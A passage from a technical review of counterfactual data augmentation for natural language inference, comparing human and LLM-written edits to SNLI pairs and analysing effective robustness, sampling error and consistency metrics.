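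Discarding edits that a second classifier rejected raised RoBERTa's agreement from 75% to 96%. This may overstate the improvement in quality, because both classifiers were trained on SNLI and could have learned the same shortcuts.

Adding either kind of edit to SNLI didn't make much difference. Accuracy on the human-revised test pairs was 71.1% without edits, 71.6% with *CREST* edits and 72.4% with human edits. MNLI scores changed by no more than about half a point.

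*DISCO* uses an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to produce revisions on a larger scale. A program splits each premise into phrases, blanks out one phrase at a time, and prompts GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the hypothesis becomes true, false or merely possible. Simple rules then discard results that use common negation words or share too many words with the hypothesis, the two cues that human editors strengthened in CF-SNLI. Finally, DeBERTa, a strong NLI model, is used to select the edits that most raise its probability for the intended label, which leaves about 75,000 pairs.

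Three crowd workers labelled each pair in a sample of 510 machine-made revisions without seeing the original, and the majority label counted. Workers labelled human revisions from CF-SNLI in the same way. The table gives the percentage of pairs that received the intended label.

| Change of label | Human revisions | *DISCO* |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment to neutral | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| Entailment to contradiction | 86.4 | 78.5 |
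| Neutral to entailment | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 82.3 | 92.4 |
| Contradiction to neutral | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| All | 82.6 | 83.1 |

A half-point lead on a sample this small is not evidence of higher quality than human writing, though *DISCO* presents it that way. The labels were about equally good overall, but GPT-3 was worse at contradictions. It often added a detail that made the hypothesis uncertain instead of false. People tend to ensure a contradiction by adding a negation, which makes the label clear but also creates a stronger cue.

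The check also measures how often workers agree with CF-SNLI's own labels, a figure Kaushik and colleagues did not report. Workers disagreed with about 17% of the labels. On about 12% of the human revisions, the majority chose the original pair's label, so they thought the edit had not changed the answer. A model that repeats the original label on such a pair has not necessarily missed the edit.

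To compare the edits as training data, the researchers added them to 100,000 SNLI pairs and trained RoBERTa-large on the combined data. They used three test sets. Two contain edited pairs, and a model had to label both the original and the revision correctly to get credit. The third contains MNLI pairs whose labels are not evident from the hypothesis alone.

| Added to 100,000 SNLI pairs | CF-SNLI's human edits | GPT-3's edits of hard SNLI pairs | Hard MNLI pairs | HANS |
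|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 51.1 | 78.0 | 65.8 |
| 8,330 pairs from CF-SNLI | 63.6 | 54.1 | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| About 65,400 pairs from *DISCO* | 64.1 | 60.3 | 80.5 | 70.1 |

People labelled both sets of test edits, so the labels should be sound, but the results clearly depend on who wrote the edits. On test edits written by GPT-3, training on GPT-3's edits helped by 9.2 points, three times as much as training on human edits. On the human test edits, the two kinds of training edits helped almost equally, although there were eight times as many machine-made pairs.

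The last two columns use data from neither process, and the machine-made edits did better there. The larger number of machine-made edits may explain this, as may the filters, since discarding high-overlap pairs should help on HANS. DeBERTa may also have contributed, because it chose which labels to keep and so passed on some of what it had learned to a weaker model.

### When a classifier judges the edits

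Many studies have no human labels and instead measure whether an edit changes a classifier's answer. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, prompted several models, without examples, to change an SNLI pair's label with minimal edits. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. With the simpler of two prompts, GPT-3.5's edits changed the classifier's answer in 56% of cases, GPT-4's in 78% and GPT-4o's in 79%. All three scores were lower when the models were asked to list the important words before editing.

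Bhattacharjee and colleagues take the results on SNLI as evidence that language models struggle with inference, but the results could equally come from errors by the classifier that scored the revisions. BERT, trained on half a million pairs, gave only 54% of CF-SNLI's human premise edits the intended label, so even good edits can score badly with a classifier of this kind.

Bad edits can also score well. In the same experiment, BAE, an attack method that swaps words to fool a classifier while keeping the meaning of the text, changed DistilBERT's answer 74% of the time. The score counts any change of answer, whether the edit changed the correct label or just caused the model to make a mistake.

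A second experiment shows how unchecked labels can distort a test set. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had to make each pair harder without changing its label, and nobody checked that they had succeeded. DistilBERT scored 86% on the original pairs, 57% on GPT-3.5's versions, 73% on GPT-4's and 81% on GPT-4o's. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three, probably often changed the label by accident, so DistilBERT lost points for correct answers. That is a likelier explanation for the 57% than GPT-3.5 having written the hardest test.

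The same problem affects two studies from January 2026. In *iFlip*, a language model revises its edit over several rounds until a BERT classifier gives the target label. The table shows how often edits changed BERT's answer, with a single simple prompt and with rounds of written feedback:

| Editing model | Premise, one prompt | Premise, with feedback | Hypothesis, one prompt | Hypothesis, with feedback |
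|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 31% | 64% | 40% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 60% | 52% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 57% | 53% | 68% |

Premise edits did worse in every case. This could mean that premises are harder to edit, but BERT is also much less accurate on human edits to the premise than on human edits to the hypothesis. Repeated attempts also have a drawback, because they favour whatever changes BERT's prediction, including SNLI's cues. The study's human raters judged only news articles, so their ratings don't show whether the NLI labels are correct. *iFlip* does report that training on its edits improved accuracy on human-revised test sets, which is better evidence than the classifier's predictions.

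*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* reports that English edits of XNLI pairs changed a multilingual BERT model's answer in only 43% to 51% of cases, compared with 87% to 92% for topic classification. The most common error in the edits was copying the input, and others involved negation and inconsistent sentences. Some of the edits that didn't change the model's answer were therefore faulty themselves, and these errors limited the gains from training on the edits.

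Researchers can evaluate machine-made edits without a judge by training a model on them and testing it on existing data. Li, Xu and colleagues did this in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023), using 5 to 50 original examples per label. Edits by GPT-3.5 clearly improved small models on SNLI and MNLI, whose test sentences did not come from GPT-3.5. Across four kinds of task, the edits helped most where GPT-3.5 was most accurate. The models of late 2026 are far better at inference than GPT-3.5, so their edits should be better too. But Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did better on NLI than the small models it helped to train, so the edits are mainly useful to someone who needs a small, cheap model.

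### When language models judge the edits

Román Jaimes used stronger models both to write and to check revisions. His method starts by looking for word pairs that give away a label in SNLI. It scores each pair of words *w* for a label *l* as

log(count(w, l)) · log [ P(l | w) / P(l) ]

An established version of this score uses the count instead of its logarithm. This favours very common words, so "in the" ranks first for contradiction. With the logarithm, "nobody is" ranks first with 8.3, and "in the" drops to about 2.

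GPT-5-mini then edited the premises of SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contained the top-ranked word pairs. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each checked whether the edit was small, the sentence was natural and the label was right. Edits were kept only if both models approved them. Román Jaimes also examined the test pairs by hand but gives no figures, so the share of labels that people would accept is unknown. Of the edits that a person checked for Ravuru and Srivastava, one in ten had a doubtful label.

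Unlike SNLI's instructions, the judges' prompt also told them to assume that anything the premise does not mention is absent from the scene. In an example from SNLI's instructions, the premise is about dogs in a field, and the hypothesis that puppies are running to catch a stick is neutral. Under the judges' rule, the pair would be a contradiction because the premise mentions no stick. Some of the contradictions they approved may therefore be neutral by SNLI's standard.

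ELECTRA-Small, already trained on SNLI, was trained further on 14,631 originals and their revisions. These were used either alone or mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, with different SNLI pairs in each pass through the data. Consistency again requires the model to label both an original and its revision correctly. All scores are percentages.

| Additional training | SNLI validation pairs | Originals and revisions | Consistency |
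|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Originals and revisions | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| The same, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The mixture gave the same consistency as the revisions alone and preserved most of the accuracy on SNLI. Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss without ordinary pairs to forgetting, but a model could also have learned to choose the neutral label less often. GPT-5-mini turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other. It never wrote a neutral pair, so only one in six examples was neutral, compared with one in three in SNLI.

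The test set has the same imbalance, so this habit would help there. It contains 468 originals and 468 revisions made with the same writer, judges and rules as the training revisions, and it repeats many of the same word pairs. The rise from 63.5% to 81.0% shows that ELECTRA-Small learned to handle GPT-5-mini's edits of these hypotheses. Román Jaimes did not test the model on CF-SNLI's human edits or on MNLI, so there is no evidence that the improvement carries over to either.

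A language model can also help without writing any training examples. Ravuru and Srivastava took surface patterns proposed by a language model, used them to sort existing MNLI pairs into groups, and then balanced the groups across labels for further training. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. The pairs keep their human labels, but the approach only works for cues that a person or model has identified.

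### Do model-written sentences have artifacts of their own?

Hypotheses written by language models also contain artifacts, which can be stronger than those in human-written hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, following the instructions given to the original crowd workers. A BERT model given only the hypothesis labelled between 86% and 96% of the new pairs correctly, compared with 72% of SNLI's original pairs.

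Repetition explains much of this. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, because it contradicts the descriptions of most photos, in which people are doing something else. About a third of its contradictions contain "swimming", whereas "sleeping", the most frequent giveaway in SNLI, appears in only about 3% of the human-written contradictions. A simple classifier correctly labeled over 60% of each model's pairs using just ten words.

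Checking the labels does not reveal this problem. The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, and with 93% of SNLI's. Each sentence about swimming in a pool does contradict its premise, so the cue is only visible when someone counts how often such sentences appear across the dataset.

Hypotheses written by the models also contain some of the same clues to the label as those written by people. A hypothesis-only BERT model trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Adding such hypotheses to SNLI could therefore strengthen those clues.

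These models wrote hypotheses from scratch, whereas *DISCO* and Román Jaimes had models edit only the premise. Keeping the hypothesis unchanged protects against cues in its wording, but a model can still leave cues in the premise. In Román Jaimes's published examples, GPT-5-mini produced one contradiction by adding "inside" to the premise and another by adding "alone". In GPT-4's hypotheses, "alone" indicated a contradiction 94% of the time. Román Jaimes tested a hypothesis-only model, which cannot use these cues because it is not given the premise. Testing a premise-only model would show whether the cues predict the label.

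## How much of a reported gain is robustness?

A method can raise accuracy on revised pairs without making a model less reliant on shortcuts. The model may have become better at NLI in general or learned the habits of the people who wrote the edits. A gain of a few points can also be due to chance. Papers that use CF-SNLI rarely separate these explanations, but readers often can with a little arithmetic on the published scores.

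### Is the model simply more accurate?

BERT's accuracy on the revised premises (RP) rose from 39.7% to 54.3% as its training set of original, unrevised pairs grew. Its accuracy on original pairs rose too, so some improvement on RP seems to come with any improvement at the task.

Researchers in image recognition had the same problem. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a changed one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the changed test, but it started ten points ahead and kept only one point of that lead. To take the head start into account, they plotted the two scores of 78 standard models and fitted a trend. A model's effective robustness is the distance between its score and that trend:

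effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy expected from the standard test

On a re-collected version of the ImageNet photo test, the trend predicted the standard models' scores almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to make models robust did not beat the trend on natural photos. The main exception was training on much more varied data, which typically added only one or two points.

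BERT's three results with original pairs give a similar trend for CF-SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues did not fit one, but a least-squares line through their scores is

expected RP = 0.797 · originals − 17.67

A model that scores one point higher on the originals therefore tends to score about 0.8 points higher on RP. The last two columns below are calculated from this line and do not appear in the papers. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

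| Model | Training data | Originals | RP | RP expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues | Originals, RP and RH | 73.5 | 64.6 | 40.9 | +23.7 |
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues | RH only | 71.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 | +7.8 |
| BERT, Yang and colleagues | Originals | 75.5 | 41.8 | 42.5 | −0.7 |
| BERT, Yang and colleagues | Originals and machine-made pairs | 79.3 | 47.5 | 45.5 | +2.0 |
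| RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues | Originals | 81.4 | 51.5 | 47.2 | +4.3 |
| RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues | Originals and machine-made pairs | 84.7 | 59.6 | 49.8 | +9.8 |

Training on human revisions puts BERT about 24 points above the line, so general accuracy cannot explain that gain. Training on the machine-made pairs of Yang and colleagues raised BERT's RP score by 5.7 points, but it also raised BERT's score on the originals by 3.8, which would normally bring about 3.0 points on RP. That leaves 2.7 points that general accuracy doesn't explain, less than half of the reported gain. For RoBERTa, 5.5 of the 8.1 points remain, if BERT's slope also holds for RoBERTa.

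RoBERTa was already 4.3 points above BERT's line before it saw any machine-made pairs. This fits a result in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which also trained models on different amounts of data to compare them at equal accuracy. There, pretraining RoBERTa on more text improved average robustness on NLI, but making BERT larger barely did.

A line through three points is weak evidence for a trend, because any two points fit a line exactly and only the third tests whether the relation is straight. The three results fall within 0.3 points of the line, and Yang and colleagues' plain BERT, which was not used in the fit, is only 0.7 points below it. But each RP score could be several points off from sampling error alone. The slope is also a little steeper between the two smaller training sets (0.88) than between the two larger ones (0.77).

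The excess can also depend on the scale used to fit the trend. Taori and colleagues used log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead of the accuracy *p*, because a point is harder to gain near 100%. On that scale, the excess from human revisions is 23.5 points, practically the same as before, but the excess for Yang and colleagues' BERT rises by over a fifth, from 2.7 to 3.3 points. Neither set of scores is enough to determine which scale is right.

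*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that some test sets have no straight trend. One example is ImageNet-A, which consists of photos that one model had misclassified. Models weaker than that one score near chance on it, and stronger models improve steeply. CF-SNLI's editors did not choose edits based on a model's mistakes, so there is no reason to expect such a sharp bend. But Liu and colleagues found that single test sets often depart from the average pattern, and their study did not include CF-SNLI. The line is good enough to show that a 24-point excess is real, but not to establish an excess of 2 or 3 points.

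A method can also beat the trend without being useful. Image models trained to resist deliberate attacks were on average 6.7 points above the trend on a test with video frames, but similar models without that training were more accurate on the same frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in accuracy on the changed test with and without the method. Human revisions do well on both measures, since BERT scored 20 points higher on RP when trained with them than when trained with the same number of original pairs.

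### Did the training edits resemble the test edits?

The same pool of workers wrote CF-SNLI's training and test revisions, so a model can beat the trend by learning how those workers edit. In an extreme case, *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) uses a program with a hand-built grammar of English to rewrite SNLI and MNLI pairs. For example, the program can add "may" to the premise, or put one sentence in the future tense and the other in the past. Fixed rules then assign the new label.

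RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, scored 92.8% on ordinary SNLI pairs but 46.3% on the rewritten ones. With rewritten pairs added to its training data, it scored 92.5% on ordinary pairs and 95.9% on rewritten ones. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, so almost all of the nearly 50-point gain on rewritten pairs would count as effective robustness.

But every label-changing edit in this experiment produced a neutral pair, so a model could do well by learning that "may" in the premise, or a mismatch in tense, means neutral. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have memorized such tricks, and their check of the labels makes this more likely. Three experts agreed with only 76% of the labels that the rules assigned to label-changing edits. For instance, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", although the tenses differ. On the MNLI pairs with these edits,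 RoBERTa-large chose the rule's label more than 99% of the time, which is more often than the experts agreed with the rules.

Li and colleagues also combined a change of tense with a second edit, such as turning the sentences into the passive. Models trained only on single edits did well on most of these combinations, which the researchers take as a sign of systematic learning. But the tenses in the combined edits still don't match, so the simple rule still works.

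People edit in far more ways than this program does, so familiarity probably explains much less of the gain on CF-SNLI. BERT's results give a rough idea of how much. After training only on revised hypotheses (RH), BERT was 7.8 points above the line on RP, compared with 23.7 points when the training data also included RP and the originals. Roughly 16 points of the excess depended on the additional data, mostly premise edits by the same workers. Some of those 16 points may reflect real learning, since premise edits are good practice in using the premise, and the larger training set may also have helped. The other 7.8 points are harder to attribute to familiarity, though the workers who edited the hypotheses followed much the same instructions.

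Machine-made revisions raise the same concern when one program revises both the training and the test examples, as in Román Jaimes's experiment. The obvious remedy is to test on revisions from a different source.

### How large is the sampling error?

RP has 800 test pairs, which are a small sample of all the premise edits that people could write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. If *n* pairs are independent and a model gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error is

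√( p(1 − p)/n )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. At 50% accuracy on 800 pairs, the margin is 3.5 points either way.

The 800 pairs come from only 400 families, though. The two RP pairs in a family share a hypothesis and most of a premise, so a model that finds one of them hard may also struggle with the other. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take such groups into account. For families with two pairs each, his formula simplifies to

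√( p(1 − p)(1 + ρ)/n )

where ρ is the correlation between the two results in a family. If the two pairs always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and the test is only as informative as 400 independent pairs. The table shows the 95% margins at 50% accuracy, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Test set | Pairs | Margin if pairs are independent | Margin if families succeed or fail together |
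|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 400 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| RP or RH | 800 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| RP and RH together | 1,600 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Nobody has published ρ for CF-SNLI, and it could be negative. A hypothesis-only model cannot get both RP pairs in a family right, so its margin of error is smaller than it would be if the pairs were independent. The correction can be much larger in reading-comprehension tests, where many questions refer to the same passage. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on one such test.

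Such corrections seem to be uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) can make these corrections. It repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score to measure how much it varies. It also corrects for the number of comparisons in a paper, which matters when researchers test several methods on several models, because on average one in 20 comparisons between equally good methods will look significant at the 5% level.

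### Comparing two models on the same pairs

The margin for a difference between two models can be smaller than the separate margins suggest. Both models usually find the same pairs easy and the same pairs hard, so part of the sampling error cancels out. As Miller shows, the variance of the difference is

variance of model A's score + variance of model B's score − 2 · their covariance

Yang and colleagues' BERT went from 41.8% to 47.5% on RP. A reader with only these two averages can't account for their covariance. Without it, the 95% margin of error on the 5.7-point gain is 4.9 points. If the examples in each family succeed or fail together, the margin rises to 6.9 points, and the gain could be due to chance.

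A paired comparison uses both models' answers to each pair, so pairs that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the pairs, the margin of error falls to 3.1 points, or at most 4.3 with clustering, and a gain of 5.7 points is clearly more than sampling error. The 20% is only an illustration, because Yang and colleagues do not report how often their models disagreed, but anyone with the models' predictions could easily calculate the real figure.

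Even the smaller margin is wider than the 2.7 points of the gain that general accuracy does not explain, and the trend line adds further uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, a test with 800 independent pairs would detect a true 3-point difference a little less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,700 independent pairs.

These margins cover only the choice of test pairs. Retraining the same network with a different random seed also changes its score, and Yang and colleagues report a spread of 2.6 points for plain BERT on RP. A larger test set would not reduce that variation, so researchers also need several training runs.

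### Does a model get the whole family right?

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called consistency, which, unlike average accuracy, shows whether a model's correct answers fall in the same families. A contrast set consists of a test example and one or more slightly edited versions of it, usually with a different correct answer. A model's consistency is the share of these sets in which it gets every example right, including the original.

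"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" introduced contrast sets for ten datasets, none of which is an NLI corpus. On NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence is true of two images, the model scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edits, but its consistency, the share of sets in which it got every example right, was only 30.1%. For film reviews, the figures were 93.8%, 84.2% and 77.8%. The falls are unlikely to be due to unusually difficult edits, at least for the reviews, because researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews.

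CF-SNLI's families are essentially contrast sets, with two differences. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, whereas CF-SNLI used crowd workers. Gardner and colleagues also provided no contrast sets for training, because a model could learn new simple rules from them.

Published accuracies put only loose limits on consistency. If a model is right on a share *a* of the originals and a share *b* of their revisions, it is right on both for at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. For BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs, the shares are 90.4% and 54.3%. Anything from 44.7% to 54.3% of the original–revision pairs could be right on both sides. The limits are wider still for an original and both of its RP revisions:

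| BERT's training data | Originals | RP | Original and one revision both right | Original and both RP revisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 22.4 to 44.6 | 0 to 44.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 44.7 to 54.3 | 0 to 54.3 |
| Originals, RP and RH (8,300 pairs) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 38.1 to 64.6 | 2.7 to 64.6 |

These limits assume that the scores on originals also hold for the 400 originals behind RP. Even under that assumption, the ranges overlap. The model trained on human revisions beat the one trained on 8,300 originals by 20 points on RP and is probably more consistent too, but the accuracies alone don't prove greater consistency. Reporting results by family could settle the question and requires no new data.

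### Is the consistency high for a given accuracy?

Consistency tends to rise with accuracy, so it needs a baseline as well. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) compares a model with every way of distributing the same number of correct answers over the test set. Relative consistency is the share of these arrangements that are no more consistent than the model. In the paper's example, one model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and another has 75% and 55%. The examples come in pairs, and a pair counts as consistent when both answers are correct, so random placement would give a consistency of about 42% (0.65²) for the first model and 56% (0.75²) for the second. The second model has higher accuracy and consistency, but its relative consistency is 37%, compared with 93% for the first.

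The same reasoning applies to Román Jaimes's results. He tested ELECTRA-Small on 468 SNLI pairs and one machine-made revision of each, and found an accuracy of 81.6% and a consistency of 63.5%. He takes the gap between these figures as a sign that the model is often right for the wrong reasons. But randomly placed errors would have lowered consistency to about 67%, which accounts for most of the gap.

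His percentages correspond to 764 correct answers out of 936, with both answers right in 297 of the 468 sets. So the model got exactly one answer right in 170 sets and both wrong in only one, whereas random errors would have made both answers wrong in about 16 sets. A model that misses the edit and repeats its answer would produce this pattern, because the repeated answer is usually right for one of the two pairs. But so would a model that got nearly all the originals right and found the revisions harder for other reasons. Separate scores for originals and revisions would help to distinguish these explanations.

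Johnson and Marasović note that their method assumes that all examples are equally difficult. This is a serious limitation for CF-SNLI, where BERT's accuracy on originals and on RP can differ by 36 points.

"Consistency" also has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues define it as giving the same answer before and after an edit, right or wrong. That makes sense when the edit keeps the correct label, but when the edit changes it, a model that gives the same answer both times must be wrong at least once.

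### What would a convincing comparison include?

First, the comparison model needs a training set of equal size. Adding RP and RH to the 1,670 original training pairs raised BERT's accuracy by 24.9 points on RP and 1.3 points on the originals. Compared with BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs, the gain on RP is smaller and accuracy on the originals is lower. Yang and colleagues did not test a model trained on an equally large set of ordinary pairs, so part of their gain may come from having more pairs of any kind.

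RP and RH also need separate scores. Human revisions raised BERT's accuracy on the two combined from 55.4% to 67.1%. That 11.7-point gain is the average of 20.0 points on RP and 3.5 on RH, so the combined figure doesn't show that most of the gain came from edited premises.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned more than the changes its editors favoured by leaving one type of edit out of training and testing on it. Joshi and He did this with CF-SNLI and found that gains on the types seen in training often did not carry over to the type left out. Leaving out each type in turn would show which ones a method can handle without training on them. Researchers can also test on out-of-domain data such as MNLI, which contains sentences that CF-SNLI's workers neither wrote nor edited. Familiarity with the edits could not easily explain a gain there, though the gain may still reflect better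 general accuracy.

CF-SNLI cannot detect a model that reacts too strongly to small changes, because all of its edits change the label. Edits that keep the label the same can reveal this problem. Li and colleagues made such edits by rewriting both sentences of MNLI pairs in forms such as "It is Alice who is driving a car". RoBERTa-large gave the same answer to the original and rewritten versions of 91.0% of the pairs, and this rose to 95.1% after training on rewritten data. For passive sentences, the figure rose only from 94.0% to 94.4%, although accuracy on the label-changing edits had risen greatly.

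A dataset can include both kinds of edit from the start. CondaQA, a reading-comprehension dataset about negation, pairs each original passage with three edits: one that only rewords the negation, one that changes what is negated, and one that removes the negation. CF-SNLI's test set could be extended in a similar way. One harmless edit to the premise and one to the hypothesis of each of the 400 test originals would add 800 pairs. This would cost $520 before verification, at the original rate of $0.65 per revision.
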